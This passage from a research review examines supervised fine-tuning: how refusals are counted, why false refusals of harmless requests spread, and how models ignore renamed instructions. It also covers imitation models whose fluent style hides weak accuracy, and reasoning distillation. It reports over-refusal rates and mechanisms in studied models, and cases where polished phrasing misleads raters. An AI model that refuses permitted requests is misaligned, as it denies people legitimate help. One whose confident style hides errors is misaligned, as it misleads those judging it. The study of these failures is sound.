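Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little effort and gives repeatable results, and it probably works reasonably well when all the models were trained on the same refusals. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss more nuanced responses.

A list of refusal phrases would have been useless for detecting refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment. After training on rationales alone, Llama responded to a question about blowing up a house by saying that it was "highly illegal and dangerous". The list would have counted this refusal as compliance because the response contains no refusal phrase. The model would then have looked dangerous on harmful requests and unusually helpful on harmless ones.

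Some researchers use trained classifiers instead. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used a language model fine-tuned on human judgements of what counts as a refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a classifier called WildGuard. A classifier can detect a refusal that contains no stock phrase, but its labels can still differ from people's. Kim and Kim compared WildGuard and their own judge with human evaluators on answers from Llama trained on rationales alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, WildGuard scored 0.60 and their own judge scored 0.81.

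A language model used as a judge can also make the opposite error and count an answer as a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a small model had labelled as refusals, and a majority disagreed with 136 of the labels. Differences in false-refusal rates between studies may therefore come from the measure as much as from the models. For the same set of answers to XSTest-Safe, Kim and Kim got compliance rates of 71%, 79% and 81% from three automatic measures and 74% from human evaluators.

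### Why refusals spread between similar requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an explanation of why a model learns to refuse harmless requests. Its formula for the carry-over between training examples, described earlier, implies that training on one refusal makes the model more likely to refuse any request it represents similarly.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless requests that sounded alarming rose together. The researchers also added up the probabilities the models gave to a list of stock refusal openings. In the early and middle stages of training, the total reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. That is one example, but the total also rose on a larger set of ordinary requests.

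The calculated similarity between harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones was high from the start and stayed high during SFT. The training had taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two groups apart. The researchers therefore added a stage called contrastive refinement before SFT, using 250 alarming but harmless questions and 500 harmful requests. At a middle layer, this stage pulled representations from the same group together and pushed those from different groups apart. The later layers stayed fixed. The researchers then ran the usual safety training with the same refusals as before.

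With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench instead of 34%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B went from answering 59% to 85%, and its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. Both models also improved a lot on XSTest, but this is weaker evidence because they had trained on the same 250 questions in the extra stage. Llama's score on one knowledge test fell from 45% to 39%. The refusal counts again came from a word filter.

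These results suggest that the refusal sentence is not the only cause of false refusals. The models still trained on ordinary refusals, but changing how they represented requests prevented many false ones. Combined with Kim and Kim's findings, this suggests that false refusals occur partly because the model represents harmful and harmless requests too similarly, and partly because a shared opening gives all the refusals one easily learned response. Changing either one can reduce false refusals.

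### Different refusals inside the model

If false refusals come from confusing harmless requests with harmful ones, the two kinds of refusal might look the same inside a model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment, then compared its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each kind of refusal, they calculated a direction, the average activation when the model refused minus the average when it answered:

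$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

The direction for justified refusals was much the same across tasks, but the direction for false refusals varied with the task. In an extended test with 12 tasks, the model refused 36.7% of harmless translation requests but only 1.6% of harmless requests to label parts of speech, so false refusals depend on the task as well as on alarming words.

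Removing the shared direction from the activations reduced false refusals from 55% to 25%, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. An adjustment designed for each task was more selective. It eliminated false refusals, but the model refused only 30% of harmful requests, which is hardly safe.

The evidence for a clear separation between justified and false refusals is limited. The original analysis rested on 48 false refusals from two tasks. In the extended comparison, a single direction accounted for 79.7% of the variation among justified refusals in Llama and 46.9% among false ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap was only 4 points for a Qwen model and 6 for a Gemma model.

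Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 groups of requests, including harmful ones, requests with missing information and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. But adding any of these directions to the activations had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more context. The decision to refuse therefore seems partly separate from the wording of the refusal. Neither study varied the refusal sentences in the training data, so they cannot show how much that wording contributed to false refusals.

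### Do refusals make a model less capable?

An older and broader claim is that refusals in the training data damage a model's general ability. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations from a chat app combined with a public dataset. They then removed the "aligned" answers, which withheld the requested information, and trained the model again.

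| Test | Base model | With aligned answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

Bekbayev and colleagues report improvements of 4% to 33% from removing these answers. The largest is on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so the model solved about 20 instead of 15. Both fine-tuned versions did worse than the base model on HumanEval and DROP, so something else in the training was harmful too.

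The filter removed about a third of the data, and the researchers did not compare this with removing a random third. Many of the deleted answers were uninformative, and some responded to appropriate requests. The gains could have come from having fewer poor answers in general rather than fewer refusals.

Kim and Kim found no consistent effect on general ability, but they compared different kinds of refusal with each other rather than with no refusals. The differences for Llama and Mistral were small, as already described. Gemma averaged 56.7 with both the refusal statement and the rationale and 56.5 with the rationale alone, while Qwen averaged 60.0 and 58.7. Scores on individual tests varied more. In mathematics, removing the statement lowered Qwen's score from 76.1 to 69.2 but raised Gemma's from 58.5 to 65.0.

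These results are evidence against the idea that the refusal sentence itself makes models less capable. They do not directly contradict the 2023 claim, because every model in the comparison trained on 256 refusals of some kind. Testing that claim would require replacing the refusals with an equal number of informative answers and repeating the training several times to see whether any difference exceeds the normal variation between runs.

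## What does a model miss when the instruction wording never changes?

If every training example has the same instruction, a model can get every example right without using the instruction. In a 2025 study of frozen prompts, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a puzzle game whose moves were always called up, down, left and right. Both models solved more than 90% of the puzzles, but they solved none when the researchers renamed the moves and stated the new names in the prompt.

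### The claim that SFT memorizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made the influential claim that reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model rules it can apply in new situations, while SFT mostly teaches it to reproduce its training data. Lin and colleagues were replying to that claim.

Chu and colleagues tested this by changing a rule after training. In General Points, a card game, the model has to write an equation that uses four card values to make 24. The training prompts included the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, and the test prompts changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. In V-IRL, a street navigation task, the training answers used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version.

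The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task with SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the share of games won in General Points and the share of correct steps in V-IRL, both under the changed rule.

| Task under the changed rule | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
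| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspiciously large, because a model that picked at random from the permitted directions would probably have done better. The model may have been giving directions the new rule did not permit. That would be a different failure from memorization, which Chu and colleagues define as producing near-exact copies of training examples. Similarly, a model that still counts a king as 10 after the rule changes can lose a game with cards it has never seen, without copying any training example.

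Another of their results suggests this. When they applied RL to a model that had already had too much SFT, its performance under the new rule did not recover, and in the failures they examined, it had reverted to the training rule.

### The fake environment

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on General Points and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The Sokoban training data consisted of 3,981 board positions, each paired with the correct next move. The test puzzles were equally difficult but used digits, letters or arbitrary symbols for the moves. For example, one prompt defined 1 as up and 2 as down.

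The researchers first checked whether the models' answers used permitted names. Most answers did early in training, but the share fell rapidly as training continued. The models could therefore follow the naming instruction at first, and SFT weakened that ability.

It was still unclear whether the changed prompt had stopped the model from finding the right move, or whether the model had found it and used the old name. To test this, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. A model that followed the instruction would fail, and one that ignored it would do about as well as before.

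They then trained new models on varied prompts. For each example, they picked four random words, used them as the names of the moves, and stated in the prompt what each one meant. This differs from Kim and Kim's varied refusal statements because here the request varies, and the correct answer changes with it.

| Sokoban model | Original names | Digits | Letters | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
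| Qwen, fixed names in training | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, random names in training | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama, fixed names in training | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, random names in training | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 0% |

The models trained on fixed names could still play Sokoban, but they ignored the prompt's definitions of the moves. Training with random names almost completely reversed this pattern, though it lowered scores on the original names by seven points for Qwen and one for Llama. The random names were words, so these models' success with digits and symbols also shows that they learned more than a longer list of names.

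This happens because every training example had the same naming rule. A model that uses the stated rule and a model that always answers "up", "down", "left" or "right" can have exactly the same SFT loss, so nothing in the data favours the first. The network that sorted stars and moons by position is another example of this.

With random names, using the definitions lowers a model's loss. If each name is one token, a model that guesses evenly among the four listed names has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, while one that uses the definitions can bring the loss close to zero. But a model may also be able to reach a low loss without the definitions. The prompt format that Lin and colleagues describe lists the words for up, down, left and right in that order, and the digit, letter and symbol tests use the same order. A model could therefore pass by copying the word from the right place in the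 list. Shuffling the list would test whether it had learned to use the definitions.

### Where the explanation falls short

The General Points results are less clear-cut. When face cards always counted as 10 in training, Llama won 71% of games under that rule and none when they counted as 5 or 7. It won 68% in the fake environment, so it was still treating them as 10. Training with several values raised its win rate to 64% when face cards counted as 5 and 72% when they counted as 7.

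Qwen did not fit the pattern. After training on the fixed rule, it still won 23% and 25% of the games under the two new rules, but only 1% in the fake environment. Its errors evidently had some cause other than persistent use of the old value.

When demonstrations contain only the answer, Lin and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Under the rule from the original study, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, Qwen won 6% of the games after training with fixed prompts and 7% after training with varied prompts. Llama went from 0% to 6%. The training games had no numbers above 10, so these tests required unfamiliar arithmetic as well as attention to the rule. Both models reached 89% only when the varied demonstrations also included worked reasoning.

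The comparison with RL is also uneven. The RL models first had some SFT on worked reasoning, which the answer-only models lacked. Qwen trained with random names beat its RL version on every renamed Sokoban test, but the RL version did better at General Points with face cards worth 5 or 7. Llama's RL version solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so it was not a strong baseline.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two puzzles and two fairly small models. They also chose which version of each model to report based on its average score across the test conditions, which could make the results look somewhat better than they would on new tests. The fake-environment result is too large for this choice to matter much, but it comes from tasks with short, exact answers, and an ignored instruction about tone or length would be harder to detect.

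Recent work on why SFT and RL generalise differently has examined other causes. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL typically trains on eight solutions per problem and SFT on one. When they matched the total number of solutions, a model trained by SFT on mathematics did about as well on other kinds of reasoning as one trained by RL. SFT did better with solutions from a mixture of sources, though the RL-trained model supplied 90% of the best mixture. However, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a difference between the methods themselves: SFT quickly adds specialised internal features, while RL largely preserves those of the base model. Frozen prompts are one reason for poor generalisation after SFT, but probably not the only one.

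### Agents that keep using old command names

Software agents face a practical version of the Sokoban problem, because developers rename commands and tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 16 simulated environments. It replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but still described what each action did.

Some agents that had been good at a task failed almost completely when the wording changed. AgentLM-13B, fine-tuned on records of completed tasks, scored 61.2 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Its score fell to 4.4 when synonyms replaced the original wording and to 3.1 when symbols did. In one case where "press" had replaced "click", a fine-tuned agent kept sending "click" commands even though the environment listed the valid commands.

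Gu and colleagues found much smaller losses in some of the agents they fine-tuned themselves. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on another version of WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9, and the model still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with symbols. In a simulated science laboratory, Gemma-3-12B improved from 38.7 to 84.7 but scored only 57.1 with synonyms and 50.6 with symbols. Fine-tuning had taught these agents something useful about the tasks, but it had also made them depend on particular names.

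Renaming can also hurt a model that hasn't had this fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 on the first version of WebShop and 1.3 with symbols, although GPT-3.5 improved slightly. The researchers therefore added a test in which each action had both its old name and a synonym, and either would work. In a simulated household, AgentLM-13B preferred the old names by about 15 to 1. In WebShop it had no preference, which suggests that attachment to old names did not cause the collapse there.

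Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, varied the tool names in training. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions about places by calling map tools. In the hardest naming test, they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. The SFT agent's accuracy fell 50.4 points below its normal level. When some of the training examples had reworded or slightly corrupted tool names and descriptions, it fell 14.9 points. But the original model's accuracy also fell 29.8 points, so it was already inclined to trust familiar names before they fine-tuned it. An agent trained by RL coped better with misleading names than the SFT agent, but its accuracy fell too.

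### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A model can learn to use the grammar of a request as a cue even when the exact words vary. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this using syntactic templates, the recurring sequences of parts of speech described earlier. They asked whether a model could learn to associate a template with a subject area, such as countries or literary genres, and then answer according to the template when the words no longer made sense.

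The training set had 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, such as the pairing of Paris with France. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. Sentences about countries, for example, used "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The wording was deliberately vague so it would not reveal the subject area.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on this data and then changed the sentences. They replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech. They also paraphrased the sentences, which changed the pattern but kept the meaning, and put each pair of names into a pattern from another subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model. The illustrations are the researchers' own, but they use an ordinary question instead of the vague training sentences.

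| Version of the sentence | Illustration | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "Where is Paris located?" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 84% | 50% |

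Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Moving the names to another subject's pattern lowered the score by 54 points with the training wording. The two smaller models lost 51 and 41 points, so the effect did not shrink as the models got larger.

This is good evidence that the models had learned to use something in the sentence to identify the subject. It is weaker evidence that they ignored the meaning, because the vague sentences had very little meaning to use. If the expected answer to one kind of sentence is always a country and to another always a genre, and the wording doesn't make clear which is wanted, then the form of the sentence is the best available clue. A model that answers a genre-style sentence about Paris with something other than "France" has arguably learned its training data correctly.

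The random-word result also suggests that grammar isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy fell to 13% on those sentences, even though they kept the usual order of parts of speech. The antonym versions kept more of the original words, so the model may have been recognising a mixture of grammar and familiar vocabulary.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from the FLAN collection of converted datasets. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on this data, scored 85% on reworded prompts they classed as familiar to it and 48% on those classed as unfamiliar. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

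The way prompts were classified weakens this comparison. The researchers could not see which templates were paired with which examples in training, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model had answered it correctly in its original wording. Prompts close to ones a model gets right tend to be easier than prompts close to ones it gets wrong, whether or not familiarity is the reason. Some of the groups also seem to have been tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's four scores on familiar prompts (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are all multiples of one eighth after rounding. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FLAN.

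Experiments that vary the training data are more convincing. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied how often questions about a person's profession used one fixed template. The more often they used it, the less accurate the model became on questions about people it had learned about. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced a stock phrase to the form of the request. The open model Tülu 3 sometimes adds "i hope it is correct" when it answers a two-part mathematics question, and its training data contains the phrase in answers to such questions. When the researchers removed the phrase from those demonstrations and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, its frequency changed with the mixture.

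### Less variety inside the chat template

The chat template is the most constant text, since its markers and role labels surround every demonstration. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that models give less varied answers inside the template than after a bare instruction.

They tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, including everyday questions and short stories. For six of the tasks, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts. Another model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity score is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt:

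$$D = \operatorname*{avg}_{n}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos\left(e_i^{(n)}, e_j^{(n)}\right)\right)$$

Here e_i^(n) is the embedding of answer i to prompt n, and ten answers give 45 pairs. Identical answers would score zero. The table gives the scores for everyday questions (ELI5) and short stories to complete (ROCStory).

| Model | Questions, full template | Questions, bare instruction | Stories, full template | Stories, bare instruction |
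|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

For the other three tasks, the researchers measured how evenly 1,024 answers were spread over news topics, travel destinations or books. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons across all nine tasks and five models.

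Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones helped only a little. Plain labels for the user and assistant also left the answers much less varied than the bare instruction did. A higher sampling temperature increased variety in both formats, but less inside the template. Asking for creativity gave inconsistent results. With one small Llama model, it made book recommendations less varied and raised the story score only from 0.20 to 0.23. The bare instruction scored 0.38 on stories.

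Each comparison in the table uses the same trained model in both columns, so the change of format must have caused the difference in variety. The comparisons do not show how the template came to have that effect. Every demonstration had the template around it, so the template could act as a cue for whatever the demonstrations taught, including a narrow style. The bare instruction is unlike the demonstrations, and a model may respond to it more as a base model would.

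Some of the extra variety may also come from worse answers, because an irrelevant story can score as high for variety as an original one. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with the full template, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%.

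They then fine-tuned another copy on the same dataset with no template at all, which is a better test of what the template does in training. Over the six tasks scored by embeddings, this copy averaged 0.51 when tested without a template, while the first copy averaged 0.42 with its template and 0.52 without it. The new copy also scored 44% in mathematics and 31% on following instructions, so its variety did not come with a loss of those abilities. But the benefit of leaving out the template depends on the task. The new copy did worse than the first at programming, and its book recommendations were less varied than the first copy's were with the template.

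Switching among several chat templates did not restore the variety. The average score was 0.40, slightly below the 0.42 for a single template. Yun and colleagues think this is because all the templates had the same structure of labelled turns. Random names worked in Sokoban because the model needed them to give the right answer, whereas the answer to a story prompt does not depend on the markers around the prompt.

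## Can fluent stock phrasing hide missing competence?

Fluent stock phrasing can hide a lack of competence from the people or models that judge an answer. In the best-known case, from 2023, crowd workers rated about 70% of an imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on ChatGPT's answers had not improved the model's scores on tests of knowledge and programming. Later studies of reasoning models mostly found that accuracy rose along with the copied style.

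### What counts as masking

Stock phrasing masks a lack of competence when fine-tuning raises the ratings of a model's answers but not its accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. If R is the average rating and A is the accuracy, masking means

$$\Delta R > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta A \le 0$$

where Δ is the change from before fine-tuning to after. Ideally, both measurements use the same questions. If people like a model's poems better and its arithmetic stays the same, the poems have hidden nothing.

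One flat test score is not enough to show that fluent phrasing is hiding missing competence. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B on mathematics answers laid out in tidy steps. The average score of its answers to general requests, as rated by a reward model that predicts human preferences, rose from −0.13 to 1.85. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 12.0% to 13.3%. But accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 39.7% to 45.1%, and the model also got better at following precise instructions, so the higher reward score may have been at least partly deserved.

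### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitation models. They collected about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset, and 10,000 examples from chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

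In the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote about 70% of the imitators' answers tied with or beat ChatGPT's. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

The researchers also gave the imitators three standard tests: MMLU for knowledge, HumanEval for programming, and Natural Questions for short factual questions. Training on the ChatGPT conversations improved none of the scores and lowered some. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

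| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The imitators' style became very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after training on the full mix. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it repeated the list format only 83% of the time, so the imitator had almost no room left to improve. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. One imitation answer, about a method in reinforcement learning, had ChatGPT's usual overview, list and closing summary, but the researchers found it completely inaccurate.

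These results fit the definition of masking, with some qualifications. The 70% figure includes ties, so it does not mean the workers preferred the imitators. The ratings and the tests also covered different questions, and the researchers removed coding requests from the human evaluation because crowd workers could not reliably judge them. Some of the improvement was real, since the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitators stayed on task.

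The Natural Questions score may have fallen partly because the test counts only answers that exactly match a reference. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can therefore lose points even when it gives the right fact. The 6,000 factual examples, by contrast, trained LLaMA to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the tests. This would explain some of the lost points better than it explains why the imitators failed to improve on any test.

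Training on more conversations soon stopped raising the ratings, but starting from a larger base model raised both the ratings and test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. But narrower imitation can work. In their own experiments, training on the factual examples closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions for the smaller LLaMA and 64% for the larger one.

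### Errors borrowed from the demonstrations

Some of the false statements in fluent answers may come from the demonstrations themselves. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama-2 base models. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA, a lighter method, keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns a correction made from two narrow matrices, B and A:

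$$W' = W + BA$$

With the researchers' setting, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, gets a correction of only 65,536 numbers.

LoRA mostly changed how the models started. Ghosh and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's, as Lin and colleagues had done. Under LoRA, the difference was largest in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. Under full fine-tuning, it was larger overall and more evenly spread. Multiplying the number of demonstrations by 52 or 326 did not significantly change the quality of the LoRA models' answers.

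The fully fine-tuned models learned more from the data, but GPT-4 rated their answers less factual. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 demonstrations scored higher for factuality and helpfulness than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. These two models differ in both training method and amount of data, so the comparison cannot show which explains the higher scores.

Human experts then marked false or unhelpful phrases in the fully fine-tuned models' answers. About 72% of these phrases also appeared in the demonstrations. One model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, took parts of its answer from demonstrations about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another, asked what causes the northern lights, gave a fluent and true description of good places to see them instead of explaining the cause. A demonstration on the subject had also covered where to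 see them.

A phrase can appear in a large dataset by coincidence, so the experts also checked whether the matching demonstration dealt with a similar concept. They attributed 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models to such demonstrations, compared with 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. These percentages do not measure how often either kind of model makes errors. They also depend on human judgement, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the exact source of an error is hard to identify.

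A separate experiment gives better evidence that copying a style can cause mistakes. A model trained on the long, detailed LIMA demonstrations often began an answer correctly and then made up facts to extend it. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the demonstrations and trained the model again, its answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. A long answer is a good demonstration only if the model knows enough to write one of similar length without making up facts.

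The findings are not evidence against fine-tuning in general. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B outperformed every model that Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned, perhaps because Meta used better data or added reinforcement learning. The researchers also warned that their conclusions might not hold for data that teaches step-by-step mathematics.

### Do reasoning students copy only the manner?

Reasoning distillation is SFT of a student model on long worked solutions from a stronger teacher model. These solutions are full of stock phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and the student could learn to write them without learning to check anything.

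Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, argue that this is roughly what happens. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a person who copies how others walk and forgets how to walk normally. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, six student models trained on its solutions, and a matching ordinary chat model for each student. They compared the number of tokens each model used on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems with the time people took.

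The correlation between a model's effort on a problem and how hard people find it averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for the ordinary chat models, but only 0.34 for the students. A higher correlation means the model more consistently puts more effort into the problems people find harder. The students wrote about as much as their teacher on average but distributed that effort differently across problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students had copied the length of the solutions without learning when length was useful.

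The students were nevertheless more accurate than the ordinary chat models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% overall and 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms. They had become better at the tasks, so this is not masking. Poor agreement with human reaction times may also be weak evidence of mimicry, since a model could solve problems well even if different problems are hard for it than for people.

The proposed mechanism has a further problem. Hu, Peng and colleagues claim that students inflate the length of their original output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, regardless of the problem. But they calculated the correlations from the logarithm of the length, and for a length C,

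$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + \log 2.44$$

Multiplying every value by the same positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so a student that made every length 2.44 times as long would have kept the 0.53 correlation of the ordinary models. The fall to 0.34 shows that the lengths changed unevenly. The factor of 2.44 came from averages for whole models, so it describes the overall increase in length but not the change on each problem.

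Lippmann and Yang (2025) make a different case for mimicry in *Style over Substance*. They analysed 17,000 successful solutions from a reasoning model and found four kinds of phrase that signalled a change of direction. "Wait" marked the discovery of a mistake, "Let me check" a verification, "What if" a new approach, and "Now I see how" a synthesis. They then instructed GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, to write solutions using these phrases.

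They fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of these artificial solutions and, separately, on the same number from DeepSeek-R1. The artificial solutions worked nearly as well, and sometimes equally well. Training on either dataset more than tripled Ministral 8B's score on AIME 2024. Models trained on artificial solutions altered to reach wrong answers also outperformed the original models.

These results show that a student can benefit from solutions by a teacher with no special reasoning training. The phrases may not have caused the benefit, because the instructions also required GPT-4o to explore alternatives, test intermediate results and go back when something was inconsistent. Lippmann and Yang count backtracking as part of style, but a student that learns to backtrack has learned a procedure.

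### Evidence that students learn more than phrases

Distillation can produce large gains from little data. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, including the wrong ones. They compared the fine-tuned model with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

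| Test | Base model | Best of the three RL models | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

The distilled model's use of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" closely resembled DeepSeek-R1's, but a model that had copied only these words could hardly have raised its AIME score by 44 points. The comparison with the RL models is less informative about SFT and reinforcement learning as methods, because the distilled model trained on full solutions from a far larger model that had already had reinforcement learning, while the RL models had to find their own solutions.

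Whether a student model learns a useful procedure depends on conditions such as the length of training. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of four sizes on 20,480 long mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and got worse on a few. After eight passes, it was better than the base model on all of them. Its score on a programming test, for instance, rose from 37.5% to 55.1% without any programming data.

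Answers grew longer early in training and later became shorter. Results tended to be worst when answers were longest, and the model then often explored one unproductive idea after another. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, kept giving long answers, and its scores barely improved or declined, even in mathematics.

This stage comes closest to empty mimicry in the study, but after one pass, the larger model's automatic reward score on general requests had fallen below the base model's. Long, hesitant solutions seem to be less persuasive than the confident summaries that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to write.

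Ren and colleagues also trained the models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game requires trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Even so, the training raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker initial scores, went from 1.7% to 2.3%. Presumably, the Qwen model had learned to try an approach, check it and go back, and already knew enough mathematics to use this procedure on other problems.

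### Telling phrases from procedure

Experiments on the training data can test whether a student model benefits from the phrases or the procedure in the solutions. Removing the phrases should reduce the benefit of training if they matter. If the procedure matters, the student should lose the benefit when the phrases remain but the steps no longer follow from each other.

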